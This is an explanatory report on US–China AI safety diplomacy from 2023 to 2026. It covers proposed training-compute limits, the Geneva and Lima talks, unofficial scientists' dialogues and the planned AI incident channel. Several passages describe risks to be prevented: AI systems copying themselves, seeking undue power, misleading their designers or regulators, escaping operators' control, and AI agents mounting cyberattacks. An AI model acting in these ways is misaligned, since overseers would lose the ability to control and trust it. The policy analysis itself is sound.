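# US–China talks on AI safety and the prospects for binding limits on training compute

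## What are the talks about, and what is a limit on training compute?

The governments of the United States and China have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and in 2026 they started a regular dialogue. At a summit in Washington that September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to create an incident channel, a line over which each government could warn the other about a serious AI incident. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Elsewhere the phrase means AI far beyond human ability. Researchers, campaigners and some AI company staff have called for slower AI development or for a much stronger measure, a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train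 an AI model. No published account shows either government proposing such a ceiling.

### Training compute

The leading AI models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A developer starts with random values, gives the network a passage of text and withholds the next word. The network produces a probability for every possible next word. Software measures how far these probabilities were from the real word, traces the error back through the network, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the network attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem, and the developer reinforces whatever led to good results. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability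 yet reached.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. It also estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, but marks that figure as speculative.

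People who want to restrain AI development usually propose limiting training compute, partly because it can be counted. A developer can calculate it before a training run begins from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their rated speed, would need about two months to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Dangerousness, by contrast, has no agreed unit, and a developer can test for it only once a model exists.

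Compute also depends on scarce, bulky equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Outsiders can follow much of the trade in these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a count based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. By May 2026 the world's AI computing power equaled around 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. If the whole stock consisted of H100s, the chips would draw up to about 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors, excluding cooling.

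More compute allows a larger network and more training data, and for years developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as compute grows. But capability also depends on training methods. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 about 137, even though DeepSeek-V3 used roughly a sixth of the compute. Developers had found better methods in the two years between the models. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts what developers can achieve with current methods, but they can achieve more under the same limit as methods improve.

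### Limits, thresholds, pauses and pacing

A compute limit is a rule that forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute. Some existing laws instead set thresholds, where a developer who crosses one takes on duties, such as reporting, but can continue training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about right, its training run used fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one, and neither rule would have stopped it.

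A frontier pause is an agreed halt to training models beyond a stated size or capability. If the governments define the stopping point in FLOP, the pause is a compute limit set close to the largest runs so far. They could instead name a capability, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help, but then somebody has to test for it and both sides have to believe the test. Not every compute limit causes a pause, since a limit at a hundred times the largest past run would stop nobody for years.

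Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models without necessarily stopping it. The term became popular in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and he expected progress to feel fast even so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, scaled back his own company's development the same month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both men were deciding only for their own companies, which can reverse those decisions at any time. Governments could write pacing into law, for example with a compute limit that rises by a fixed factor each year.

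### Binding agreements, political commitments and who can make them

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whatever the governments call it. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. Biden and Xi made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation or face retaliation.

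The difference matters a great deal within the United States, where the Constitution lets a president make a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all hundred attend. Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which can bind the country internationally without a two-thirds vote. Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles, for example, needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress. Either way, enforcing a compute limit would probably require legislation, because it would restrict what private companies do in the United States. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but in practice the party leadership decides.

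Sixty-seven Senate votes would be hard to get, because senators have disagreed about whether to hold talks at all. When the news site Semafor asked senators for their views in May 2026, they did not split along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the administration's plan for talks and spoke of "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted as a partner and thought a dialogue would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

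Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between government delegations. Unofficial dialogues, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials or company staff. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Participants can try out definitions and raise ideas that a serving official would not want on the record. They have no authority to negotiate or make commitments, so a compute limit would have to come out of official talks.

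### Why these two countries

Almost all large-scale training happens in the United States and China. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimates in Epoch AI's database of notable models as of August 2026 and found that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in it. The database covers only selected models and many of its entries are estimates, but the two countries' share is so large that an agreement between them would, for now, cover most of the training runs people worry about.

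The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including domestically made chips. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, account for part of the gap.

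The figures for China are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese firms also rent computing power in data centers abroad, which US rules generally permit. Epoch AI points out that a count of smuggled chips leaves out this rented compute. The total used to calculate every share is also growing very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

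The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on which test is used. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the firm's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. Some of that gap appeared only when the index changed its tests, since the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. But the new version is probably the better guide because, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of it rests on private questions or held-out answers, which are harder to prepare a model for.

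Other measures suggest near parity. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index in April, gave a gap of 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored less than 5% below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the same month. But it also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April 2025, so a gap of under 5% corresponded to a lag of more than seven months.

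It is more useful to measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, and the estimates agree fairly well. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. So the United States has a large lead in hardware but a much smaller one in models.

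### The risks each side has raised

In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the planned talks aimed to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, meaning terrorists, criminals and others outside government control. China had raised much the same worry in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for cooperation against AI misuse by terrorists and organized crime.

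Cyberattacks are a closely related fear, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws will do so for any user. US officials have looked for this ability in Chinese models. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 when the company was about to release the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Bessent has since said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

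Both governments worry about military accidents. A system that misreads radar data, or a drone that fires on the wrong target, could start a clash that neither side intended. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons addressed the most serious of these risks. At the September 2026 summit, the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

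The two presidents sound quite different on loss of human control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and that the operators cannot stop. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and some of the most prominent American warnings have come from company executives such as Amodei. The US government has also wanted to discuss its grievance over intellectual property, which has little to do with safety. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to top the September agenda alongside the risks of frontier models.

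### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- **15 November 2023:** Biden and Xi, meeting in Woodside, California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024:** The two governments hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
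- **16 November 2024:** Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **July 2025:** China proposes a world AI cooperation organization.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump visits Beijing, on the dates that Fudan University (2026) gives. The two presidents agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.
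- **21 July 2026:** Reuters reports plans for AI talks in September, the first under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relays.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing.
- **24–25 September 2026:** Trump hosts Xi in Washington. They agree on the incident channel and the term "super intelligence", in the account of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
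- **18 November 2026:** Xi makes a pitch for cooperation on AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open, reports Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- **December 2026:** The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

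## What did the two sides discuss before 2026?

The official record before 2026 consists of only two summits between Biden and Xi, at Woodside and Lima, and one day of talks between delegations in Geneva. After each meeting, both governments published their own summaries, or readouts, none of which contains a proposal to limit training compute. Over the same years, unofficial groups of scientists and former officials discussed much more ambitious measures, including registration of large training runs and ways to verify an agreement.

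### Woodside, November 2023

At Woodside the two presidents affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), lists the talks among areas for more dialogue and cooperation, alongside a working group on narcotics. Its passages on AI do not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer and that neither government had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

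Xi also complained at Woodside about export controls, investment screening and sanctions. He called the effort to hold back Chinese technology a form of containment and asked Biden to lift the sanctions. This dispute, which later took over the Geneva talks, was already in the open when the presidents agreed to hold them.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times about the private conversations (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). He recalled that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries had to cooperate on AI, but felt far less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process. Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, did not agree to hold the first formal talks until April 2024, when they met in Beijing.

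### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The two governments described the coming Geneva meeting differently. American officials told reporters that it would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and that they expected no concrete results. They hoped to prepare for later rounds, Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reported. One official also ruled out joint work on frontier research and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters article *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. China announced a wider agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include export controls.

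Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, also took part. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the same agencies as the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated in *China's readout* (2024).

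Each government afterwards published a few sentences on what it had raised. The Americans had talked about using AI for sustainable development and making systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy". They had also raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, pointed out that Watson did not explain what misuse she had in mind. Radio Free Asia had reported the day before that the Americans would bring up the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, but neither government's statement mentions military uses.

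The Chinese delegation said AI should serve people and remain safe and fair. It wanted the United Nations to lead global governance of AI, while the American readout has only a general phrase about building global consensus. The Chinese delegation also protested against American "restrictions and repression", according to the English version on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs' translation has the milder "restrictions and pressure".

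Both governments described the tone as constructive, and the Americans wanted to keep communication open. But the two sides issued no joint statement, began no joint project and set no date for another round.

### Why did Geneva achieve so little?

The usual explanation is that the two governments sent different kinds of people. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give nearly the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* and advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in future.

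Four people who attended support part of this. They told The Times that the American delegation came with high hopes, and that the Chinese treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper does not identify the four or the governments they worked for. The one participant it names, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the US State Department. The Chinese readout confirms that the Chinese delegation protested about the restrictions, but does not show how much of the day this took up.

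The delegation lists fit the explanation less well. Chhabra and Center both held posts in technology policy and national security, and neither ran a laboratory or a testing body. Yang Tao was a diplomat, but four of the agencies in his delegation dealt with technology, industry or the economy. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China, already regulated chatbots and other generative AI in China. Most of the participants' names are not public, so outsiders cannot count the technical experts on each side.

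The two sides differed in who was in charge. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observed that the foreign ministry's North America department had led the Chinese side, with the agencies that know AI in a supporting role. On this reading, Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady relations with Washington, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk, a difference that sending more engineers to Geneva would not have settled.

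Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs Brookings' China center, blames the failure on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The announcements on the eve of the meeting support his account. China had left itself room to raise its own concerns, and the United States had publicly refused to negotiate on the biggest of them, export controls. With more preparation, the two governments might have moved that issue to another meeting, or at least found out earlier that they disagreed about the purpose of this one.

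It is less clear whether preparation would have made the Chinese delegation more interested in extreme risks. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials were sincerely less worried. He says they cared most about spreading AI through the economy, found misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) rather abstract, and suspected that any American proposal to restrict a capability was a trap. Remler doubts that China was as uninterested in highly general AI, or as unaware of its dangers, as it claimed. He points out that leading Chinese developers have complained openly about having too little compute.

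The two views lead to different expectations about later talks. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials could come to share the American worries as evidence builds up. Singer sees signs of this in the Shanghai AI Lab, which has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. If Remler is right, the Chinese negotiators may have already understood the risks and talked about chips because they needed them. The evidence does not settle which view is closer to the truth, and each could describe different people in the same delegation.

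Some observers dispute that the Geneva talks failed. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, described a meeting of mid-level officials from which both governments had expected little, and said it was valuable as a precedent. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the meeting brought no significant results but wrote that the two sides had identified critical risks for further work. Neither Sullivan nor the two readouts list those risks.

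### The Lima statement, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, Biden and Xi declared that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout also records their shared view that both countries should address AI risks, improve safety, and develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

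The main Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits AI risk and military AI. The ministry included both points in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which it posted about three and a half hours later. Someone who read only the first document would think the two presidents had agreed on less than they had. But only the nuclear sentence deals with a specific use of AI.

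Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made this statement before, and that he saw no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons to a machine (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He worried more about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in this area. He wanted to start with a basic principle and build on it.

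Sullivan later wrote that even this principle took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would be seen to disagree with a close partner if it agreed. Beijing had also suspended separate nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had declined only months earlier to sign a document on the same subject at a conference in Seoul. Sullivan declined to explain why China's position had changed.

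The presidents' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under its wording, either military could let AI analyze early-warning data or recommend a response, as long as a human made the decision. Some descriptions of the statement are broader, including that of the Times, which called it an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order a launch. The presidents did not define human control or arrange any way to check it.

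Neither government had to give anything up. The United States had declared in 2022 that humans would keep control over its nuclear weapons, and American officials had been pressing China to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other decided. They think the negotiators settled only when and where to announce the commitment. A compute limit would be much harder to agree on, because both governments would have to stop companies from doing something those companies want to do.

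### Why was there no second round in 2025?

The gap in the talks began under Biden. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed in principle to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. The Geneva meeting took place less than six months before an American election, which gave both sides a reason to wait. A week after Geneva, RSIS warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks.

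Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he had received no assurance that Trump's team would continue anything agreed there. He told The Times that he urged them during the handover to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem very interested. Sullivan was defending his own policy, but Geopolitechs, which follows the subject from the Chinese side, also described the American government as lukewarm about restarting safety talks. It added that the two countries' real negotiations on AI had centered on chip exports and restrictions on compute.

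Trump's domestic policy took the same approach. In January 2025 he revoked the order that had required companies to report their largest training runs, and that July his administration published an AI plan with the word "race" in its title. Having just dropped a reporting requirement at home, the administration had little reason to discuss stricter rules with its main competitor. Its attitude changed only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly.

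### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from China and the West kept meeting throughout this period. The best-known series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in 2023. Its organizers included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Andrew Yao of China, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Participants signed a public statement at the end of each meeting.

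They first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. In a joint statement, they asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centers and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also introduced the idea of red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it.

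The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, made the red lines specific:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
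- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

The participants also asked each government to register training runs above a set amount of compute or a set level of capability. They suggested that countries admit foreign AI products to their markets only if an international audit found the producing country's rules good enough. The Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who has advised Beijing on AI governance.

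In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed an international body through which national safety authorities could prepare for AI emergencies, with "tripwires" that would signal approaching danger. It also called for funding for verification research, so that states could check developers' safety claims and eventually each other's. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants urged governments to agree on red lines whose observance others could verify, and developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

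None of the four statements sets a ceiling on training compute. The compute figure in the Beijing text would only trigger registration. The red lines come closer to a frontier pause, since a developer whose model could improve itself without permission would have to stop. But that limit would be based on a capability, which is hard to test for. This is presumably one reason the later statements cover verification at such length.

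### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua University dialogue, whose members include former officials, is older and covers only national security. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, the participants published a glossary of AI terms. Negotiators who define "autonomous" or "human control" differently can easily think they have agreed when they have not.

R. David Edelman, an American participant who once worked in government, said on Brookings' podcast that such meetings give outsiders time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of one problem, which serving officials don't have. Governments can also disown whatever the outsiders come up with. He said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other. He and his Chinese counterparts both fear that terrorists or criminals could use AI to build biological weapons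 or attack computer systems. Hass added that several meetings can pass with no apparent progress before the discussion suddenly moves forward.

CISS, the Tsinghua institute that co-runs the dialogue, suggests in the introduction to *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) that keeping channels open may itself be an important way to reduce risk. Edelman expects more of dialogue and says nobody wants a conversation for its own sake.

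### Did unofficial ideas reach the governments?

The nuclear statement is the most likely case of unofficial talks influencing an official one, because the Brookings–Tsinghua participants had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi met in Lima. They may well have made the idea of human control over nuclear launches more familiar in Beijing. But the principle was already American policy in 2022, and US diplomats had been pressing it on China directly. The International Dialogues are an even less likely source, because their red lines don't cover nuclear launch decisions.

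Other similarities also have earlier official origins. Like the scientists, Chinese officials now talk about keeping AI under human control and away from terrorists, but both aims were in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, before the scientists' first statement at Ditchley. The scientists could still have influenced officials in private. Fu Ying and Xue Lan were well placed to pass ideas between the two groups, and such influence is rarely recorded publicly.

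Specialists disagree about how much to expect from unofficial talks. According to a commentary on the website China-US Focus, a formal AI treaty was unlikely in the near future, and the most productive discussions of military AI would probably remain outside government. Sullivan values the unofficial meetings but thinks nothing can replace direct talks between governments, even if those start modestly. By 2025, the unofficial groups had worked out much more about limits than officials had taken up. The readouts from Woodside, Geneva and Lima contain nothing about registering training runs, setting red lines for AI capabilities or verifying what the other side does.

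## What did the two governments agree in 2026, and does any of it bind them?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. By the end of September, their governments had a named AI dialogue and had agreed to set up an incident channel, which is more than Biden and Xi achieved. None of the published results is binding. China's accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings do not mention training compute, and neither do the lines on AI that news agencies quoted from the American fact sheet on the Washington meeting.

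### Beijing, 13–15 May

Two days after Trump left Beijing, the White House wrote in its summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that the presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase is vague, but Chinese officials have since described the AI dialogue as part of that relationship. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The remarks Xinhua published include no date or agenda.

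Less is known about what the presidents themselves discussed. The Wire China relayed American press reports that the summit agenda had three AI topics: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government had confirmed this, but the list is believable because all three subjects came up again in the autumn.

The two sides seem to have mostly avoided the chip dispute, which had taken over the Geneva talks in 2024. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said during the visit that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to Fudan University. Trump at first said the issue "didn't come up", then added that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted to develop its own.

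### New York, 20 September

In early September Reuters reported that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, would lead the American side in AI talks later that month. Citing two people briefed on the discussions, Chen (2026) wrote in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such a meeting.

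Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to discuss AI and tariffs. On the Sunday, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, but the Associated Press found no specifics about AI in the Chinese account.

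This was the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, but they had already held talks in Geneva in 2024. Some outlets, including Fortune in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), called it their first.

The people in charge had changed completely since Geneva. Bessent and He were far more senior than the officials who had met there, and they already ran the trade negotiations. This probably helped them get an agreement in front of the presidents within a week. But officials bargaining over tariffs can easily treat AI as one more item to trade, and the Treasury, unlike the Commerce Department's CAISI, does not test AI models.

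### Washington, 24–25 September

Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and guard together against misuse, according to the translation in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump was resisting curbs on the technology, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The results the governments then published closely match Xi's modest wording.

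The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. The passages on AI match almost sentence for sentence, so negotiators had presumably agreed on a common text. In both, the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", announce a next exchange, and agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The words "next exchange" suggest that both governments counted New York as the first.

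The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The American text, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

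The White House also announced that both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's eight points do not include this agreement. According to Yonhap, Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US documents will use it. Two months later, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), translated Trump's term literally (超级智能) when summarizing his remarks, but used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence for Xi's. Chinese officials apparently don't mind Trump's name for the technology but have not adopted it.

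Having two names for one dialogue is manageable in diplomacy but would cause more trouble in a rule. A government that promised to report every "SI incident" could later argue that the promise covered only superintelligence in the researchers' sense, not accidents with ordinary models. A definition could prevent this, but neither passage contains one.

At the same summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but it could matter in an AI accident involving weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements might make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone.

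### What would the incident channel do?

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The Washington–Moscow line carried written messages by teleprinter, not phone calls, and the 1963 memorandum that created it had an annex describing the route of the circuits and the equipment at each end. By contrast, the AI channel so far rests on a single sentence in each government's text.

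Neither sentence defines an incident. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, a description that could cover the theft of a model, a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent, or a system that its operators can no longer stop. He later suggested that each side should warn the other about its own models. But if a criminal group downloaded the weights of a Chinese model, ran it on rented servers in a third country and attacked an American hospital, the Chinese developer might never learn of it. The Chinese government would then have nothing to report.

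An outside proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, gives a fuller list that includes misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state would go through other channels. That exclusion is sensible, since a government under attack would hardly treat the matter as a shared technical problem. But it depends on knowing who is responsible. In the first hours of a cyberattack, when the channel would be most useful, the victim often can't tell a foreign intelligence service from a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent. Each government would therefore need a way to ask whether an attack came from the other without making an accusation.

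The September texts also do not name the agency on either side that would answer an alert. An alert about a malfunctioning model is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and can quickly reach someone with the power to act. A foreign ministry could pass a message to political leaders but would need technical help to interpret it, while a testing center such as CAISI could interpret the message but would need help reaching those leaders. Each government will also often depend on the company that built the model to learn of an incident, so the speed of a warning will depend on how quickly companies must report incidents at home as well as on the connection between the two governments.

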